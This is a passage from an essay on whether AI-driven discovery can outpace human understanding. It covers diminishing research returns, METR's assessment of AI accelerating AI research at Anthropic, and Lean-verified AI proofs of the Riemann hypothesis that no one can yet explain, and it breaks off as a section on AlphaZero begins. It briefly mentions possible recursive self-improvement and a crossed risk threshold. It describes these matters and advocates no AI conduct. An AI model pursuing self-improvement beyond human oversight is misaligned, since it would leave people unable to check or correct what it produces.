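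From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. Keeping it going took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell 18-fold. Across the American economy, research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, halving every 13 years. The number of researchers grew 23-fold over that period, yet the growth that economists attribute to new ideas slowed by almost half.

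These figures depend on measuring growth in percentages. Going from one million transistors to two million counts the same as going from 1,000 to 2,000, although it adds a thousand times as many. Anyone who counted the transistors added would conclude that chip researchers had become far more productive. Neither measure shows how much people have to learn. If a doubling takes 18 times as much research as it used to, it may also produce many more findings, so the backlog of findings people have yet to understand could grow even as research productivity falls.

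### Chollet's model

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that scientific progress is only linear. The number of scientists had grown about tenfold in fifty years, and computers had become a million times faster since 1960. Yet he doubted that anyone understood physics fifty times better in 1990 than in 1940. He reasoned that the first people in a field make the easy important discoveries, so each later one takes more effort. In his view, this growing difficulty roughly cancels out the growth in resources.

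To illustrate this, Chollet imagined a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each, and choose whichever remaining discoveries give them the most impact. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He called this an exponential decline and concluded that exponentially growing resources produce linear progress.

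But in an exponential decline, each researcher would achieve the same fraction of what the previous one did. Here the second researcher achieves 39% as much as the first, and the third achieves 79% as much as the second. The first three together achieve 1.7 times as much as the first alone, which is close to the square root of three. If the total keeps growing as the square root of the number of researchers, and that number doubles every ten years, total impact doubles every twenty years. That is still exponential progress, at least until the field runs low on discoveries.

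Chollet also applied the exponential decline to an AI that improves its own code. Each discovery helps the AI work faster, but is worth less than the last by a fixed factor. If each were worth half as much as the one before, all of them together could never be worth more than twice the first. The AI's speed would level off while its discoveries kept shrinking, so its progress would fall toward zero. This argument depends almost entirely on the fixed factor, which his own simulation doesn't support. He also allowed that progress could be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make.

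Chollet had no data in 2012, but he later added a note saying a 2018 article provided some. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, wrote it with Michael Nielsen, the physicist who had debated with Vinge twenty years earlier. They showed 93 physicists from leading departments pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and asked which was more important. The physicists rated every decade from the 1940s through the 1980s below the worst decade from the 1910s through the 1930s. In chemistry and medicine, later discoveries rated slightly higher than earlier ones, but the improvement was tiny compared with the growth in scientists and funding.

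Their survey compares only the best few discoveries of each decade, so it would miss an increase in the number of good ones. If Chollet is nevertheless right that progress is linear, a community with fixed capacity could keep up with the important findings indefinitely, though it would have to find them among an exponentially growing number of papers.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough argument that machines won't escape diminishing returns in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He criticizes the idea, which goes back to Good, that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and a steep curve isn't enough. For example, in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve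 to world population growth and found that the population would become infinite on November 13, 2026, when it was actually about 8.3 billion.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad grants that machines are very good at handling large stocks of knowledge, but argues that fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents", so the remaining problems are just as hard for a machine.

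He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous and the last tenth didn't change, the whole would be only ten times faster. If the nine-tenths became ten times faster instead, the whole would be 5.3 times faster. Improving hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate power, and one slow step can hold up the rest. Hardware also faces physical limits. When he wrote, the best transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

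Thorstad's last argument is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. This is less convincing, because whether growth is linear depends on the scale. The chess and Go figures are Elo ratings, and every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly while its odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially.

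Even if Thorstad is right about all of this, progress too slow for a singularity might still outrun people. He points out that intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he thinks is too slow to be what people mean by an explosion. But the findings in the earlier table also doubled every two years, and the community with fixed capacity understood only 3% of the new ones by year ten.

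### The burden of knowledge

Research may also get harder because researchers have more to learn before they can start. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, calls this the burden of knowledge. For a 2009 paper, he matched American patents with their inventors' dates of birth. Each decade, the average age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years and the number of inventors per patent rose by about 17%. Inventors also became less likely to switch fields.

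Jones found that inventors in fields with a lot of prior knowledge were no older at their first patent than other inventors, but they were more specialized and worked in larger teams. His explanation is that people who face more knowledge can either study longer or specialize more, and that in fields with the most prior knowledge they mostly specialize.

In a 2010 study of Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, Jones estimated that they began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. They didn't make up for this by being more productive later in life. With Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi, he had also found that the average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Some of these trends could have other causes, since expensive equipment also encourages large teams and a shortage of academic jobs can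 delay careers. But the burden of knowledge explains why age, specialization and team size all rose together.

People did the research that Jones and Bloom's group measured, so neither set of results shows how much a machine would slow down.

### Learning as a brake

The burden of knowledge may be what has kept discovery from outrunning understanding. Suppose that researchers have careers of forty years and must learn everything known in their field before they can add to it. If this takes ten years, they have thirty left for research. If the field grows until learning takes twenty, each of them produces a third less. If it took forty, nobody would have time to discover anything until someone found a quicker way to teach what was already known. The field's discoveries slow it down, so it can't get far ahead of what people have learned.

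Researchers can ease the problem by specializing. If they divide the field in two, learning takes ten years again instead of twenty, though nobody understands the whole field. At least one person still understood enough to make each finding. That gives the expert community some protection, but it doesn't protect lawmakers or the public. Even the experts may depend on two or three people who will eventually retire.

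A lack of understanding does not slow every discovery, because people can find out that something works without knowing why, as surgeons did with ether. Mokyr's history suggests that such findings rarely lead to others. A lack of understanding therefore mainly slows findings that build on one another, which are also the ones that could multiply fastest.

Automated research could largely remove the burden of knowledge. Of the two reasons research gets harder, this is the only one that ties discovery to human understanding. A new human researcher has to spend years learning what earlier ones knew, but a company can copy a trained AI model in minutes. The model could also build a tenth result on its first nine before anyone had read the first. Fishing-out would still slow the model down, but not by making it wait for people to learn.

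### METR's estimate at Anthropic

Some of the best evidence about what happens when machines take over part of the research comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

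The main public evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. METR included models that Anthropic had never released, dating each by when most employees got access to it. After October 2025, scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. As with Elo ratings, "twice as fast" depends partly on the scale. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

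METR also relied on other evidence, but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors go faster. Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redactions. The METR team was not unanimous, and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The public has to take much of this on trust. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its work. It does depend on companies for access. Even so, an estimate by outsiders who saw the internal data is better evidence than a company's own account.

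METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa points out that this doesn't mean the models were improving 12 times faster, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

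The two figures may be compatible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra research labor a doubling would take. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. If they used to account for half of it, for example, they would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
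2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labor has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labor has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate for October 2026 is about ten times.

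If she is right, ten times as much labor produced twice as much progress at Anthropic, so research productivity fell about fivefold. Ideas got harder to find, as Thorstad would expect, but progress still sped up. In Bloom's data, the number of American researchers grew 23-fold in about seventy years, whereas AI may have given Anthropic the equivalent of a tenfold increase in about one year. Diminishing returns have kept progress moderate partly because societies can't train researchers very quickly.

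This acceleration may not last. Thorstad criticizes the philosopher David Chalmers for arguing from a single early moment in the history of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. METR's estimate covers about a year at one company, and a slow period before late 2025 could make the increase look larger than it was. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but concedes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

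Nor did METR measure open-ended work, discoveries in other sciences, or how well Anthropic's researchers understand what they are making. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that staff had left some experiments undone when setting up an idea meant a day or two of work, and that with AI's help they now test many more. It seems, then, that people still make many of the important decisions and that the brake has loosened without coming off. The brake was probably weak in this field to begin with, because developers can train a neural network without being able to explain how it works. (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.)

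### Experiments, equipment and regulators

Many sciences have steps that take longer than an AI training run. Suppose a drug takes three years to design and nine years to test and get approved. If AI designed it overnight, the whole process would only shrink from twelve years to nine. A wheat breeder has to wait for the plants to grow, and a physicist who needs a larger particle collider may wait decades for governments to pay for it and engineers to build it.

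But these delays limit how soon a project can finish, and not necessarily how many finish each year. If companies began testing a thousand new drugs a year instead of fifty, the results would start to arrive nine years later at twenty times the old rate. To run that many trials, they would need more patients, doctors and laboratories, and regulators would need more staff. Shortages of these people and facilities would probably hold back medicine for a long time, but they matter much less in mathematics.

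The delays also give people time to learn. Researchers could use the nine years of a drug's trials to study how it works, and a regulator could refuse to approve it until someone had explained it. The need for understanding would then again limit how soon the drug could be used, though not how soon it could be discovered. Regulators have seldom required such an explanation, and doctors used anesthetics and lithium long before anyone could explain how they worked.

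### What data would decide

Another few years of Anthropic's scores would help show whether the acceleration is lasting. If AI gave the company a one-time boost, the scores should jump and then climb at the old rate, but if each model helps build the next, they should climb more and more steeply. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers a good way to tell such patterns apart, which is to fit several curves to past data and compare how well each predicts data it has not seen. By April 2026, three of Epoch's four measures of AI capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. To measure how quickly returns are diminishing, researchers would also need yearly figures for the labor and computing power used, and much of the relevant evidence at Anthropic is still secret.

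Data from other fields would test whether the acceleration spreads beyond AI. The number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending fell for half a century. A sustained rise would be strong evidence that machines can speed up discovery by more than the loss of easy discoveries slows it, even where experiments are slow. Because approvals come years after the research, successful early trials would be a better first measure.

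None of these figures would show whether people were keeping up. To find out, researchers would have to sample findings made by machines and, a year later, ask independent experts to explain and defend them. They could also count how many further results machines had built on each finding before any person understood it. As long as that number stays near zero, human learning still limits the pace of discovery. If it rises every year, that limit is weakening, even if progress turns out to be much slower than METR's estimate suggests.

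## Whether a result that nobody understands counts as progress

A survey of this kind would be easiest in mathematics, because checking a result and understanding it are separate tasks there. A computer can settle within a day whether a proof is correct, while doctors may test a drug for years and still disagree about whether it works. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved two versions of the same famous conjecture about six weeks apart. Experts worked through the first proof within two weeks. Mathematicians certified the second within a day, when nobody, including the man who released it, could yet explain it.

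### What a proof checker establishes

Most proofs are arguments in ordinary language, written for people who already know the field. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede point out that such proofs often have gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. The standard explanation for why they are still convincing is that someone could in principle fill in every gap. A formal proof spells out every step from the axioms, so a computer can check it.

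To prove on paper that the sum of two even numbers is even, it is enough to write 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). In Lean, a number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. The proof has to supply that number, *a* + *b*, and then turn (*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) into (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*) by citing the laws for reordering and regrouping a sum. A small program called the kernel checks that each step is valid. It would also accept a proof with ten thousand unnecessary steps, so a correct formal proof can be nearly useless to a reader.

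Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives an example involving the zeta function, whose zeros are the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians leave this function undefined at 1, but in Lean every function needs a value everywhere. An early Lean version of the hypothesis depended on the value at 1. If that value had been zero, the formal statement would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with prime numbers. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current version excludes 1.

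Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, believed he had proved that nine different square numbers can't form a 3×3 magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. A journal's reviewer doubted it and suggested that he formalize the argument in Lean. One step failed because it required certain polynomials never to take a square value, and Fukui had shown only that they were not squares of other polynomials. That wasn't enough, because a polynomial such as *t*² + 1 isn't the square of another polynomial but still equals 1, a square number, when *t* is 0. AI agents did most of the typing, but Fukui still learned exactly what he had failed to prove. Formal checking can therefore add to understanding, at least for someone who already has an argument in mind.

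### Two versions of the Riemann hypothesis

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. A smooth formula estimates that there are about 4.36 × 10^97 primes below 10^100. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by less than 10^51, so roughly the first 47 of its 98 digits are correct. In general, the hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to *x* is not much larger than √*x*.

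The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that the error is not much larger than *x*^θ for some fixed θ below 1. If θ were 0.9, only the first six or so digits would be certain. In terms of the zeta function, the full hypothesis puts every zero that matters on the line where the real part is ½, while the weaker one rules out zeros with a real part greater than θ. Before October 2026, nobody had proved this for any θ below 1.

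Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof stood out among the 377 results OpenAI announced on October 6. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts. By October 19, experts had unpacked it and found what Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had pioneered, and both were among those who worked to understand it.

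On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covered the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. It was 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, accompanied by a four-page note but no paper. According to Fukui, Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument, and that posting an enormous unreadable document would be inappropriate.

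Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had listed four conditions for trusting a Lean proof. The formal statement has to be the right one, and the code has to compile, prove that statement, and not exploit a flaw in Lean. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the proof met all four. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools showed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement exactly. Several separately written checkers had accepted the proof, including two that have formal proofs of their own reliability.

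The Riemann hypothesis became a verified finding in one day. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard from a news report of November 24: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

A very different proof of the same result appeared on the day of Alpöge's release. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written for human readers. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Mathematicians could at least read Masullo's argument, but they had much better reason to believe Alpöge's.

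### What people could explain by early December

People soon worked out the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online atlas, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. As *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes it, the proof runs as follows:

1. For suitable combinations of functions, a weighted sum over the primes up to *x* never rises much above √*x* throughout certain very long ranges of *x*.
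2. A zero to the right of the line would eventually push the sum above this bound, so there are none there.
3. The zeros are arranged symmetrically about the line, so there are none to the left either.

Number theorists can explain steps 2 and 3. The difficulty is in step 1, which uses chains of about √*x* theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote the most detailed guide to appear in the first days, with the help of three AI systems. By November 22 it was 265 pages long. Rubinstein explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide reduces the hard estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright. On November 24, three number theorists proposed an open collaboration whose goals include a proof that humans can read.

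The next day, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a Lean version they had made with Claude. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026), which traces parts of the proof across three versions, quotes them calling it a "rewriting". The compact edition has 112,827 lines, about 1/150 as many as the original. Fukui quotes a warning in its documentation that no mathematician had read it through.

On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The next day, Holtz (2026) offered a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* but said it leaves out the arithmetic bound on which everything depends. Even if the manuscript *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is complete, number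 theorists will need time to absorb it.

Twelve days after the release, people could explain how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the estimate, but most accounts still relied on Lean's verification of the estimate. This is real progress for such a short time. Torres also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects distilling the ideas to take years.

### The two proofs and the recombination view

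If breakthroughs are new combinations of known parts, people who know the parts should be able to follow them fairly quickly. The quasi-Riemann proof fits this well. Experts recognized the ideas, some of which were their own, and needed less than two weeks to follow the proof.

The proof of the full hypothesis also draws on existing mathematics, including most of the number theory of the last fifty years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites. Yet nobody could explain the proof when it came out. It may contain more than known parts, since the Lean and Mathlib communities looked forward to explanations of its "new ideas". Or it may be a recombination too, as nearly anything is if the parts are small enough, but one so intricate that knowing the parts doesn't help much in understanding the whole.

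The comparison is weak evidence either way, because the two proofs differed in several other ways, including length. Alpöge mentioned in his note a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real one was about 60,000. At ten minutes a page, reading that would take five working years. Alpöge also guessed that most of it was unnecessary, and Sernau's rewrite suggests he was right. A first proof is often much longer than it has to be. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, and most mathematicians ignored him. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages in 1824.

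In October, experts also had a written account, though a poor one, while in November they had only code and a short note. Buzzard made his remark about four days after the release, while Quanta's article appeared thirteen days after OpenAI's announcement. This difference in timing matters less now, because the second proof is more than thirteen days old and people still can't explain the central estimate. But two weeks is a very short time to judge either proof.

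Selection also complicates the comparison between the quasi-Riemann proof and Alpöge's. The quasi-Riemann proof was the most prominent of 377 results, while Alpöge's was not picked from a larger group. Quanta Magazine singled out the quasi-Riemann proof as one that experts had unpacked, "unlike other recent AI proofs", and two of the people best placed to understand it were available and interested.

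The October proof does show that AI can settle a major problem by combining ideas that experts already have, in a way they can then follow. To test the November proof more fairly, someone would first have to write a version of reasonable length. If number theorists who knew all the parts still couldn't explain it after a year or two, that would count against the hopeful reading of the recombination view.

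### From a first proof to a textbook

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026), a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medalist, describes what normally happens to a proof after someone finds it. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible, and adds to the goal each time he sees how someone could meet it without helping mathematics. He ends up with five stages, and in each of the last four, work can arrive faster than people can deal with it.

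| Stage | What happens | What piles up beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A person or an AI finds a proof | |
| Verification | Someone checks that it is correct | Unchecked proofs |
| Exposition | Someone explains it clearly in writing | Correct proofs that are hard to read |
| Acceptance | Referees and other mathematicians digest it and use it | Readable papers waiting for referees |
| Canonicalization | The field works it into its standard theory and textbooks | Published results that nobody has connected |

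When Tao wrote in August, an online database of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős already contained dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for. Some of the submitters had said they weren't qualified to check the proofs. Lean can verify these proofs, as it did Alpöge's in a day, but they then have to wait for someone to explain them.

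Much of OpenAI's October release got stuck there. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) counted 372 results in 719 files and found poor attribution and some serious errors. She argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new. Later that month, *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite the papers. Tao posted a sketch of a proof that Siegel zeros, a hypothetical kind of exception to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, do not exist. The next day, his *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026) proposed an exercise in using AI to deepen people's understanding of such arguments.

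AI-generated proofs can be clearly written. Tao cites an independent test in which experts graded four AI systems' solutions to ten unpublished research problems for both correctness and clarity. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions.

But Tao also thinks exposition can be too smooth. When a human author struggles with a step, the paper usually shows it, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. An AI system may remove these signs and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. As a young man, Tao worked through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers, and he credits the struggle with teaching him how Bourgain thought.

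A verified finding has passed the second stage. It becomes understood somewhere in the fourth, once other mathematicians can explain and debate it. Later generations keep that understanding through the fifth stage, which Tao considers the slowest and most valuable.

Speeding up one stage of research may only move the backlog to the next. Suppose a field can find and verify 1,000 proofs a year, write up 200, referee 100 and work ten into its textbooks. Each year, 800 more proofs are left waiting to be written up, 100 to be refereed and 90 to enter the textbooks. If AI then writes up all 1,000 clearly, 900 are left waiting to be refereed instead, and the textbooks still gain only ten. The 1,000 clear papers would help anyone who needed a particular result, but the field as a whole would absorb no more than before.

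### The four-color theorem

Mathematicians have lived with a proof they couldn't fully read before. The four-color theorem is the claim that anyone can color a map with four colors so that no two neighboring countries match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with the help of a computer. They argued roughly as follows:

1. If some map needs a fifth color, there must be a smallest map that does.
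2. Every candidate for that smallest map contains at least one of almost 2,000 particular arrangements of countries.
3. If a map contains one of these arrangements, someone can replace it with a smaller map and turn any four-coloring of the smaller map into one for the original.
4. The smallest map that needs a fifth color would therefore not need one, so no such map exists.

The computer mainly checked the third step for each arrangement. No one could do this by hand, and in 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem meant admitting an empirical element into mathematics. In 1997 another team found a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, but it still required a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a general proof checker, much like Lean, could verify from start to finish.

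The situation was almost the reverse of the one in November 2026. Appel and Haken understood their strategy from the beginning, but people weren't sure whether to trust the computer's calculations. The calculations in Alpöge's proof are about as trustworthy as they can be, while people are still trying to work out the strategy. By the definition used here, the four-color theorem is an understood finding, because mathematicians can explain, defend and criticize the method. Many of them still want a reason why four colors are enough that doesn't come down to checking hundreds of cases.

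For decades nobody found such a reason, but textbooks still included the theorem, and reducing a problem to a list of unavoidable arrangements became a standard method in the study of networks. So a result can pass through all of Tao's stages even if part of its proof remains too long for anyone to read.

Human proofs can also become too long. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra, takes up hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. Mathematicians announced it complete in 1983, but one part was missing until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in more than 1,200 pages. Fukui notes that no referee ever read the whole proof. But each part had at least one author who understood it, whereas Alpöge's proof had parts that no human had written or read.

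### An AI-generated algorithm that its authors explained

A paper that appeared three days after Alpöge's release shows a better way to publish a machine's ideas. In it, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song describe a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Four cables can connect five towns in 125 ways, and 19 cables can connect 20 towns in about 2.6 × 10^23 ways, so a computer can't try them all in a large network.

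A simple method sorts the possible links by cost and keeps adding the cheapest one that doesn't close a loop. Sorting a million links takes about 20 comparisons per link, and sorting a billion takes about 30. For decades, computer scientists had wanted an algorithm in which the number of comparisons per link stops growing, so that the total time is proportional to the number of links. They already had one that relied on random choices, and the new paper provides one that doesn't.

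In a November 2026 blog post, "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", Scott Aaronson quotes the authors' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The authors verified, simplified and clarified these ideas before releasing anything. In Tao's terms, the AI did the generation, and people did the verification and exposition. At least three people therefore presumably understood the result when it came out, and others could start learning it from them.

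In this case the understanding may be worth more than the algorithm. The best earlier methods were already so close to the ideal that few users would notice a difference. Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published one of these methods in 2002. They proved that no method based on comparing costs could be faster by more than a constant factor, but they couldn't work out how fast theirs was. If the new algorithm also works by comparing costs, theirs must have been just as good, and people had been able to use it for 24 years without knowing that it solved the problem.

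### Knowledge or understanding

In *After Math* (2026), De Toffoli and Duede argue that a correct proof nobody can follow gives mathematicians an answer but not a solution. Their first example is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for a flowing fluid can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that they can. De Toffoli and Duede say people expect a proof to be both logically valid, which a machine can check, and intelligible, so that mathematicians can see what makes the theorem true and use the ideas elsewhere. In the past, nobody could write a long valid proof without grasping some of the ideas behind it, so validity nearly always came with intelligibility, but AI has separated the two.

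They hold human proofs to the same standard. An insightful argument that fails to establish its conclusion isn't a solution either. This seems a fair way to judge both Masullo's draft and Alpöge's code.

The mathematician William Thurston made a similar point in 1994. In a passage that Tao quotes, Thurston wrote that mathematicians are not trying to meet a "production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs", and that success means helping people think more clearly about mathematics. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, took this position in a joint statement, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that companies were treating famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them had only ever been a proxy for understanding. Sanderson (2026) adds in *If math is more than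 proof* that a proof loses its value as a proxy once someone can generate it without understanding it. Tao goes furthest and would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, "even if it has been formally verified".

Someone who puts understanding first can still be impressed by a result. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) tells students that understanding is the goal, but also greets Alpöge's proof with "Amazing!" and looks forward to learning how it works.

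On the other hand, a correct result is useful immediately. Number theorists had spent decades proving theorems that begin "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true". One concerns a primality test that Gary Miller devised in 1976, which searches for a number, called a base, that shows *n* is not prime. Eric Bach proved that if the hypothesis is true, every *n* that isn't prime has such a base below 2(ln *n*)², so testing a 300-digit number requires fewer than a million bases. Once Lean had confirmed Alpöge's proof, anyone who ran the full test could be certain of the answer without knowing what a theta lift is. Other methods could already prove that a number is prime, so this wasn't a major advance in primality testing, but many other theorems that had depended on the hypothesis also became unconditional that day.

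Philosophers of science disagree about whether such a result counts as progress. Alexander Bird argued in 2007 that science makes progress when it accumulates knowledge. Most number theorists had long believed the Riemann hypothesis, partly because computers had found more than ten trillion zeros exactly where they should be, but they didn't know it was true until November 21. On Bird's account, gaining that knowledge is full progress, even if it rests on the authority of a proof checker. Mathematicians already rely on other people's authority for most of the theorems they use.

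In 2016 Finnur Dellsén proposed that science makes progress when scientists become able to correctly explain or predict more of the world. Alpöge's proof did little at first to help anyone explain the primes. But mathematicians could now say with certainty how far the count of primes might differ from its estimate, which is arguably prediction. The proof might therefore count as some progress even on an account based on understanding.

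Each account has problems if applied strictly. A computer could quickly verify a billion additions of ten-digit numbers. The results would all be true and most would be new, but nobody would call them a billion advances, so accumulating knowledge can't be enough unless some of it counts for more. If only understanding counted, surgeons would have made no progress when they began using ether, which spared patients pain even though nobody knew how it worked. The understanding-first view is much more convincing in pure mathematics, where people often want a theorem mainly for the ideas in its proof.

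The two Riemann proofs illustrate this. Radziwiłł told Quanta that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker version. If that is right, the November proof added less to what mathematicians can do than its fame suggests, and much of its remaining value must lie in its ideas, which people don't yet understand. Yet only a week after the proof's release, Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, called it perhaps the most momentous event in the history of modern mathematics. Evidently, many mathematicians count a result as progress before they understand it.

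Whether progress can outrun understanding also depends on how progress is defined. If progress consists entirely of understanding, it can't by definition, but people would be just as puzzled by the accumulating results. The question is open only if verified findings count as progress in some sense before anyone understands them. It seems best to count them, as Bird would, and to keep a separate count of how many of them people can explain.

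Fukui calls the difference between the two an "understanding debt". He thinks people will have to close this gap, because "methods only travel through minds", and nobody can use a long chain of theta lifts on another problem without knowing why it works on this one. That was true as long as people did all the research, but Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and an AI system might apply the same technique to other problems before any person had learned it.

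## Whether human understanding can be speeded up

In the earlier model of a growing backlog, people keep up only if their capacity to understand findings doubles as often as the findings do. That capacity could grow if more people joined the field, if each of them learned faster, or if someone found explanations that made each result easier to learn. AI might help with the last two. It has already helped people shorten the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and write a guide to it, but that doesn't show how well people learn from a machine. The most direct evidence on that comes from chess.

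### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became much stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that the program used but human players did not, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

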